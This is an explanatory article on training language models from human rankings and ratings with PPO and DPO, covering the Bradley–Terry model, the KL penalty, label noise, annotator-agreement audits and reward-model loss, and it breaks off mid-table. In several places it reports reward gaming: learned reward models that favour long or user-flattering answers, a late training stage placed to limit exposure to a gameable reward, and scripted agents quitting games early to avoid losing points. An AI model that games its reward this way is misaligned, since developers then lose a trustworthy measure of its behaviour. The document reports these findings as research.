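# Learning from Rankings and Ratings with PPO and DPO, and What Noisy Subjective Labels Do to It

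## Training a language model on human judgements

Preference training is a stage in building chat models such as ChatGPT. People compare or grade a model's answers, and developers use those judgements to make the answers people liked more probable and the others less probable. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually uses an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to the judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Both methods rely on human judgements of what makes a good answer, and people make mistakes and disagree.

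Developers use human judgements because a good answer is hard to define in advance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to increase its score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases where such rules rewarded unintended behaviour, including programs that quit a game early to avoid losing points. A rule for "helpful" or "well written" would be even harder to get right.

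### The model before preference training

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It generates a response by sampling one token after another, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt x and the action is the response y, so "policy" means the language model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability it assigns to y given x.

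Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that this text need not contain examples of following instructions. Lambert (2025) shows the effect in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a fully tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

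The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers continue the model's next-token training on those answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the model that established the standard recipe (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Developers then make two copies of the SFT model. Preference training changes one copy, called the policy. The other, called the reference model, stays frozen so that developers can measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

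One reason to train on preferences rather than pay for more demonstrations is that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Lambert adds that a demonstration gives the model something to imitate token by token, whereas preference training works on whole responses and also lowers the probability of the kind of response people rejected.

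### One prompt and the labels it can receive

MultiPref, a public set of about 10,000 preference pairs, includes the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces two responses to it. Response A is 356 words long and covers a numbered list of factors, starting with style. Response B is 53 words long and leaves the choice to the individual's taste. An annotator who slightly prefers B could record that in several ways. The table gives invented labels for this prompt, with two more responses, C and D, for the ranking.

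| Format | What the annotator records | What training can use |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | B is better than A | One preference pair: B chosen, A rejected |
| Ranking of four | B, D, A, C, from best to worst | Six preference pairs, from "B over D" to "A over C" |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | A gets 3, B gets 4 | Two separate scores, or one pair with a gap of 1 |

A single ranking can produce many pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Ratings preserve some information about how much better one response is than another, at least if the annotator uses the scale consistently. In HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset where annotators rate each response from 1 to 5, Zhang and colleagues treated a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

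All of these usually end up as hard labels, which state only the winner. A soft label instead gives the probability that an item wins, or the share of people who preferred it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) already used a simple soft label in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, recording a 50/50 split when a person judged two items equally good. They discarded the pair when the person could not compare them.

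### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison says which response won, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that every response has a reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

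The last expression is the logistic function of the margin, r_A − r_B. If one response has a reward of 1.2 and another 0.4, the margin is 0.8 and the model predicts that people will prefer the first 69% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players estimates the probability that one beats the other. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

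The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both does not change the result. Rewards of 11.2 and 10.4 also give 69%. A single reward therefore means nothing on its own. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score of −14.5, which a reader can interpret only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

The formula allows for some inconsistency. At a margin of 0.8, it predicts that 31% of judgements will favour the response with the lower reward, even when annotators are careful. It accounts less well for mistakes on easy pairs. At a margin of 5, the predicted chance of a reversed choice is below 1%, but a tired annotator can click the wrong button on any pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the probability of a reversed choice at 5%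 or more at any margin.

### The objective that PPO and DPO share

Given rewards, the obvious aim is a policy whose responses earn high ones. Pursuing that alone goes wrong, because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it saw in training, and a policy under enough pressure will move away from such text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. The quantity to maximise is

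E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when policy and reference model agree exactly, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses to which the reference model gives little probability.

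The weight β sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each unit of drift from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1.2 and 0.4, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. With β at 1, the policy that maximises the objective gives the better response a probability of 69%. This rises to 83% with β at 0.5 and to above 99.9% with β at 0.1. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model even when moving further would earn more reward. With a small β, even slight differences in reward can change the policy a lot, and some of those differences will be artefacts of a badly fitted reward model. Rafailov and colleagues mention that the penalty also preserves variety, whereas unrestrained training can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

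PPO optimizes this objective by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy in small steps. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum by minimizing a loss on the preference pairs.

### Flipped labels and contested labels

A flipped label marks the worse response in a preference pair as the better one, when one response really is better. For example, if a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the two responses are Canberra and Sydney, an annotator who marks Sydney as better has produced a flipped label. The noise rate, ε, is the share of preference pairs with flipped labels. A contested label is one that careful people disagree on because their tastes, values or readings of the task differ. The necklace pair is plausibly an example, since some people want the 53-word response and others want the list.

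Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, similarly distinguish noise, meaning unwanted variation that hides a true label, from signal, meaning disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experience. They place labelling tasks on a scale. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so disagreement there is a mistake to fix. They would keep disagreement about whether a remark is sexist as data, because that question has no single right answer.

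Preference data seems to sit nearer the second end. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to matters such as length, format and unclear prompts. One prompt read "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as a server, the other imitated the server's command line, and both are reasonable readings of the prompt. The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest, because annotators also split over responses containing errors, some because they missed the error and some because they minded it less. Kraus and Kroll warn that subjective tasks also produce plenty of ordinary mistakes.

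Most training methods treat flipped and contested labels alike, largely because the training data doesn't distinguish them. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, with no field for the reason behind the choice. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money, so most disagreements went undetected. When several people do judge the same pair, developers commonly take the majority vote and discard the minority's judgements before training starts.

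Even complete counts of the labels can't distinguish disagreement between readers from labelling errors. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the short necklace answer and 40% prefer the long one. Their labels would be split the same way if everybody preferred the short answer but 40% of the labels were flipped (ε = 0.4). The Bradley–Terry model fits the same margin in both cases, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that is evenly split, the best policy gives the short answer 98% of the time.

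If the dissenting labels were mistakes, that is a good result despite heavy noise. If they were sincere, the policy has overridden the preferences of four readers in ten, and whether that is acceptable depends on whom the model is for, which data cleaning cannot settle. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the average annotator's preference may be the wrong target for their own model. For text that affects a minority group, for instance, the judgements of that group's members might deserve extra weight.

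### History and present use

Inferring a goal from comparisons predates large language models, and Kaufmann and colleagues trace its modern form to two independent papers from 2011. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks. Their contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to text. People chose between summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the summariser against it. InstructGPT extended this to general instructions in 2022, and annotators preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. DPO appeared in May 2023 but, by Lambert's account, had little visible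 effect until later that year, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate and released strong models trained with it, such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

Developers now use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) alongside preference training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines RLVR as replacing the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based checker. The checker might compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes preference training as training taste against a learned judge, and RLVR as training judgement against a program. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes a gradual shift from preferences to checkable rewards. Lambert, in the November 2026 edition of his book, calls RLHF "now just one piece of post-training" and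 says most current innovation is in RLVR and reasoning.

Modern training recipes still include a preference stage. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts, and the models in *OLMo-Detect* went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. The RLVR stage used PPO for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, so the use of PPO does not prove that the reward came from human preferences.

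Wang and colleagues explain why developers keep both kinds of reward. Checkers work only for tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and they can mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". Reward models built on human judgements cover almost anything a user might ask, but they also give answers high scores for bad reasons, such as being long or agreeing with the user's opinions.

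*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, takes an open base model through eight stages. It puts RLHF last because a learned reward is easy to game and a late stage exposes the model to it for less time. On Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges answers against those of an early GPT-4, the RLHF stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the monitored maths and instruction-following tests changed by at most 1.3 points. GLM-4.5-Air, the vendor's tuned version of the same base model, still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%.

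Chang and colleagues used GRPO for this stage, a relative of PPO that omits one of PPO's networks. They chose it over DPO because they wanted rewards for the policy's current responses rather than for a fixed dataset. They collected no new labels and took every score from an existing open reward model. They found that a higher score did not always mean a better response.

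## Collecting rankings or ratings and checking how far to trust them

Teams that collect their own labels first have to choose between ratings and comparisons. A rating describes one response on its own, so two low ratings show that both responses to a prompt are bad. A comparison can't show this, because "B is better than A" can be true of two excellent answers or two useless ones. However, one annotator's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, and an annotator can become stricter or more lenient over a long session. Comparisons avoid that drift because annotators only have to put two responses in order, but some annotators tend to prefer whichever response comes first.

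Many researchers also prefer comparisons because they expect people to find them easier. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, cite research to that effect going back to 1948. Comparing two long chatbot answers can still be slow. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers from models of differing ability, and 10.4 minutes when the same model had written both. Preference training usually resembles the slower case, because developers tend to sample both responses from the policy.

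### The same responses in both formats

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons agree. They used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Thirteen crowd workers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the pairs, choosing either response or "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the labels of three. They then converted the ratings into comparisons, counting the higher-rated response as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. The converted ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons for 59% of the pairs.

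That figure counts a pair as a contradiction when one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which happened for 45% of the pairs. The formats produced opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs, or a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

Some of the conflict also comes from using different people. To measure agreement between people making comparisons, Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth worker's choice against the combined choice of the other three, giving half credit when only one side was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. The same rule applied to their table of ratings against comparisons gives 63.1%, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. The format probably has some effect of its own, since two combined labels ought to agree more often than one worker agrees with a combined label. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did both the rating and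 the comparing on 42,000 pairs, also gave conflicting results for 58% of them. Most of these conflicts again involved ties, and it picked opposite winners for 8.9% of the pairs.

Ratings of individual responses are too coarse to separate many pairs. About 80% of the human ratings were above 4, which leaves little room to distinguish a good response from a better one. When several people rated the same response, the fourth worker's rating differed from the rounded average of the others by 1.08 points on average. A one-point gap between two responses is therefore no bigger than the usual disagreement about a single response, and converting such gaps into preference pairs will produce many unreliable labels.

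The format can also change what people pay attention to. In one case that Bansal and colleagues examined, the workers who compared two responses chose one for being dense and called the other dull. The workers who rated the responses marked the dense one down for its density and for straying from the instructions.

These differences carry over into evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses. When people compared responses with answers from an older OpenAI model, the win rate was 45.1% for picks based on comparisons, 39.2% for picks based on ratings, and 33.9% for unselected responses. When people rated the responses instead, the advantage of comparisons disappeared, with gains over unselected responses of 4.3 and 5 points. A claim that one label format trains better models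 is hard to interpret without knowing which format the final test used.

A simulation can show how much a learner gets from each kind of label without the differences between people. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated six kinds of feedback for simulated robots and cars, including ratings from 1 to 10, pairwise comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons in their ten test environments. As the researchers added noise, the rewards learned from ratings and from comparisons both moved further from the true reward. Rewards learned from scores for clusters of similar situations were less affected, but people would find such scores hard to give.

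The simulated annotators never got tired or misread a question, and the researchers chose how much noise to add to each format. The study therefore casts doubt on the idea that comparisons are inherently more informative, but it cannot show which format people fill in more accurately. It also did not involve language models.

Neither rankings nor ratings have proved clearly better, and a team can collect both. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) did so for open-ended prompts, with 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. The ratings cover 15 responses to each of 50 prompts, with 25 people rating each response, which is enough to show how opinions are distributed as well as their average. Collecting that many ratings per response would cost too much for a large training set, but a team can afford it for a sample.

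### Auditing the labels

An audit starts with overlap: several people label the same items without seeing each other's answers. The simplest result is the raw agreement A, the share of items on which two people give the same label. Raw agreement can mislead because some matches happen by luck. Two people who toss coins between two responses agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − A_chance) / (1 − A_chance)

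A_chance is the agreement two annotators would reach if each answered at random but kept their overall proportions of answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two annotators each choose the first response half the time, A_chance is 0.5. If they agree on 76% of pairs, kappa is (0.76 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.52.

Kappa is misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. In a check of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when assistants should use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa was 0, because annotators who accept pairs at those rates would be expected to agree just as often by chance. An audit should report the raw agreement and the mix of answers alongside kappa. When different groups of annotators label different items,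 Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, and it can account for the order of the points on a rating scale.

Repeated items help tell careless labelling from real differences of opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, ten participants came back after three days and compared 75 pairs a second time. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. This rose to 73.9% for pairs where they had first called a response "much better" and fell to 58.6% for "slightly better". With so few pairs, that gap could be due to chance, but the researchers still restricted their main test to "much better" labels.

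The opposite pattern appears in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where annotators scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. When annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every new score was within one point of the old one. That is a generous margin on a five-point scale, but the annotators still seem to have been fairly consistent in their own judgements. They disagreed with each other about what counts as similar in meaning, which more careful annotators would not fix.

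Reversing the order of the responses in a pair tests for position effects. Feng and colleagues had language models judge each pair in both orders and counted how often the preferred response changed. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. For human judges, it was 33.2% on complex tasks. Not all of this comes from position, because people also change their minds when the order stays the same, so an audit should also repeat some pairs in the original order. If annotators repeat their choice on 80% of pairs in the original order and 70% in the reversed order, the ten-point difference is roughly the effect of position. Randomising the order of every pair in the main dataset stops position effects from systematically favouring one source of responses.

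Rewording a question tests whether people are responding to its substance, provided both versions mean the same thing. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that many labels may not record genuine preferences, gives "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a valid pair. It rejects pairing "accurate" with "accurate and complete" because the second version adds a criterion.

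| Check | What a poor result suggests | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Several people label one item | Mistakes, different tastes or different readings of the task | Mistakes that everyone makes |
| One person labels an item twice | Guessing, inattention or a weak preference | A misreading that the person repeats |
| Same question, new wording | Judgements that depend on phrasing | A misreading that survives the rewording |
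| Same pair, reversed order | A pull towards one position | Bias towards length or format |
| Two identical responses, or one obviously broken | Inattention | Poor judgement on difficult pairs |

None of these checks detects a consistent misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three can pass every consistency test. To find the problem, researchers need to interview annotators about how they read the instructions, or run statistical tests for questions that work differently in different groups.

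Checking whether annotators give the same answer twice is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, five annotators produce 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They set a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Over 20 repeats, someone who is consistent 80% of the time can easily score from 60% to 95%. That many repeats is usually enough to identify someone who clicks at random, but too few to rank careful annotators.

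Adding reworded items costs more, and Ghafouri and colleagues' estimate of the staff time looks too low. They allow two to four hours of skilled work to write 1,000 reworded pairs, which is less than 15 seconds per pair. Their most thorough version, which repeats 20% to 30% of items after a week or two and includes interviews with 10 to 20 annotators, adds at least 50% to the cost.

### From agreement to an error rate

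Researchers often treat disagreement as noise. In *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured agreement on pairs of Reddit summaries among human annotators, two language models and the dataset's own labels. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, which they took to mean that roughly 25% to 45% of labels were noise. Before adding artificial noise in their own experiments, Gao and colleagues listed 19% to 37% of crowd workers' labels on the chatbot test MT-Bench as noisy. The 37% matches the disagreement rate implied by Feng and colleagues, who cite 63% agreement between people on the same test.

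This overstates the error rate in the simplest case. If one response really is better and two annotators disagree, only one of them is wrong. They can also agree because both are wrong. Suppose each annotator makes an error with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e, and taking the answer below one half, gives

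e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

By this formula, agreement of 57% implies an error rate of about 31%, the 63% on MT-Bench implies about 25%, and 76% implies about 14%. Subtracting agreement from 100% would give 43%, 37% and 24%. Subtraction is correct only when one of the two labels comes from a source that is always right, such as an answer key.

When agreement is low, the formula's error estimate is sensitive to small changes in agreement. If a team measures 57% agreement on 200 pairs, sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of about 50% to 64%, which corresponds to error rates from 24% to nearly 50%. Below 50% agreement the formula has no solution, which suggests that the sample is too small or the assumptions are wrong.

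Annotators are rarely equally careful. With two people, the formula can only give a kind of average, but three people who label the same pairs allow an estimate for each. For annotator 1,

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

where A₁₂ is the agreement between annotators 1 and 2, and so on. If the three agreements A₁₂, A₁₃ and A₂₃ are 74%, 66% and 62%, the error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. This still assumes one right answer and independent errors.

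Pairs also differ in difficulty, which pushes the true error rate above the formula's result. If half the pairs are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and the other half so hard that everyone guesses, annotators agree on 75% of pairs. The formula then gives an error rate of 15%, but the true average is 25%, the same as the rate of disagreement. If errors on each pair are independent and no pair has an error rate above 50%, the true average lies between the formula's result and the rate of disagreement. For the figures from Liang and colleagues, this puts the average error rate between 31% and 43% at the lowest agreement, and between 14% and 24% at the highest.

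Shared mistakes do more damage because they make bad labels look reliable. If every annotator is fooled by the same confident falsehoods in 20% of pairs and judges the rest correctly, agreement is 100% and the formula gives an error rate of zero. Feng and colleagues suggest this could happen because people overlook small errors in long answers or favour answers that match their own false beliefs.

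Language models are also likely to share mistakes. On 300 prompts in *TaP* (2025), a project for generating preference data automatically, people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time and language models more than 90%. The formula would put their error rates at 11% and 5%, but only approximately, because the judges could also choose a tie. Models trained on similar text may share a bias, such as favoring long answers, so their higher agreement is weak evidence that their labels are better.

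The formula doesn't work when there is no right answer. If 60% of readers sincerely prefer one necklace answer and 40% prefer the other, two readers picked at random agree 52% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of 40%.

Repeating items avoids part of this problem, because a person's own preference can serve as the right answer for that person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice 68% of the time when shown an item again, which corresponds to a random error rate of 20%. The error rate was 15% for "much better" labels and 29% for "slightly better" labels. These are rough estimates from ten people, who may also have remembered some of their earlier choices, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

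If everyone had the same preferences and each person made random errors 20% of the time, two people would agree on 68% of pairs, the same rate at which one person would agree with themselves when judging the pairs twice. If two people agree much less often than each agrees with themselves, they probably differ in taste or in how they read the task.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by reading examples. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair and marked the winner as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both responses. The researchers called a pair diverging when annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2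 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

Zhang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The weighting penalises large differences more than small ones, so these values cannot be used in the error formula above. They also put back the pairs with high disagreement that the original release of HelpSteer2 had left out. Anyone measuring agreement on the released pairs alone would have overestimated it.

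They then sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
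| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects what individuals want rather than annotators' mistakes. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, with some annotators preferring the longer response and others the shorter one to the same prompt. This matters to anyone who treats long answers as a bias to remove. The two datasets differ a great deal on refusals, probably because of their prompts, so the percentages should not be generalized to other preference data.

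The evidence is good for the range of causes but weaker for the share of disagreements that are plain mistakes. The researchers built their list from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of them checked it on 50 more from each. Their agreement on the causes was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6. They also had to infer causes from the text, so a misclick on a pair whose responses differ in length looks the same as a disagreement about length. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, and none of the ten categories covers misclicks or tired guesses. Having the same annotators label the pairs again would have helped to distinguish stable preferences from momentary choices.

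### Whether a label records a preference at all

Ghafouri and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether the annotator had a preference before being asked. They draw on an old problem in survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. Some people choose A over B in a direct comparison but rate B higher, a reversal that psychologists had described by 1971.

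Ghafouri and colleagues derive four kinds of label from this work. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference. A constructed preference is one the person forms while answering, so it can change with the wording or context. A measurement artefact comes from confusion about the task or careless reading. The fourth is a genuine preference, which may still be unsettled.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for similar items that the same person had scored inconsistently. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses in conversation, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of nearly alike items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in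 PluriHarms. For the median annotator, the share of inconsistent pairs was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figures are a poor guide to how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. A person who scores two different answers differently is not necessarily inconsistent. The rate also depends heavily on how the pairs are selected. In a robustness check in the same paper, which used the same similarity threshold but a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 55% were inconsistent.

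The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases where the prompt, response and model were all the same but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person rated the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A third gave 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt.

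Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares cover only inconsistent cases and can't show how many labels in PRISM are non-attitudes, because the selection left out everyone who gave similar scores twice. The classification is also partly circular. One test for a non-attitude was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. The "Hello" scores may also reflect the scale as much as the person, since it is unclear what score out of 100 a correct greeting should get. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves recommend an acceptable-or-not judgement for such content.

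PluriHarms tested the effect of wording. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of judgements differed by more than 30 points within a pair. One person gave a score of 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version. Judgements were strongly sensitive to wording in 24.2% of cases for the reactor pair, but only 5% for a pair about executives at Goldman Sachs. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, and 7.9% of judgements clearly rated the two in the opposite order. The test used only seven pairs, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

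Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped the prompts by theme and calculated how widely each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected if they had grouped that person's scores at random. The more consistent people, those below the median on this ratio, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. They then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful.

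The headline result is much weaker evidence about noise than it appears, because the ratio measures variation across different prompts, not across repeats of the same prompt. Someone who gives a mild prompt about animal cruelty 20 and a graphic one 95 has a large spread but may be judging carefully, while someone who gives every prompt in the theme 95 counts as highly consistent. This could also explain part of the link with harsher scores, since people who rate a whole theme near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

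The filter was also drastic, removing half the annotators. The paper's appendix reports that the majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did, but neither count is connected to the 18.6%. Still, the result shows that verdicts from five annotators depend on which people a team happens to pick.

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, including that better statistical models of noise, with separate settings for each annotator and item, could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that the four kinds of label need different treatment, since a team should drop a non-attitude but fix the question that produced an artefact. This is a fair point about collecting data, but their further argument, that inconsistent people systematically give more lenient harm ratings, rests on the doubtful measure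 of spread.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over many labels removes only random errors. If a phrase makes most people judge a request more harshly, more labels will reproduce the effect. The reactor prompts support this, with average scores of 79.6 and 64.7 for what the researchers consider the same request. Averaging did work on the other two equivalent pairs, where the averages differed by about a point or less, even where individuals changed their scores a lot.

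A simpler explanation is that the annotators were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. But annotators can pass a few checks and still lose attention during a long session, and a bored annotator might well take less care over a greeting than over a political question. Either way, a labelling project has reason to drop trivial items and offer an "unsure" option.

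In response to concerns about cost, they argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative, though they do not know the minimum needed to improve a dataset. They also argue that human preference data still matters as checkable rewards spread, because safety training, personalisation and evaluation depend on it. They concede that the problem may be less common in other preference datasets, most of which cannot be checked because they contain no repeated items. They did not test whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

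## Fitting a reward model and optimising against it with PPO

During training, a policy keeps producing new responses that annotators haven't judged. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the existing labels and use it to score any response to any prompt. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fitted the reward model to rankings on about 33,000 prompts, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

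A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Developers take the SFT model, remove the layer that produces next-token probabilities, and add one that outputs a single number. They read that number at the last token, after the network has processed the prompt and the whole response. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved computing power and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

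### Learning from rankings

For a preference pair, let m be the margin, r_chosen − r_rejected. The loss is

L = −log σ(m)

where σ is the logistic function. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the recorded choice. Its gradient with respect to the network's parameters θ is

∇L = −(1 − σ(m)) · (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected)

Each training step therefore raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor 1 − σ(m), the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, scales the gradient.

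Suppose the reward model gives the short necklace answer 1.2 and the long one 0.4, a margin of 0.8. The loss is 0.37 if the label marks the short answer as better, but 1.17 if the label is flipped, because the margin then counts as −0.8.

| Gap between the two rewards | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if it disagrees | Push if it agrees | Push if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
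| 0.8 | 0.37 | 1.17 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
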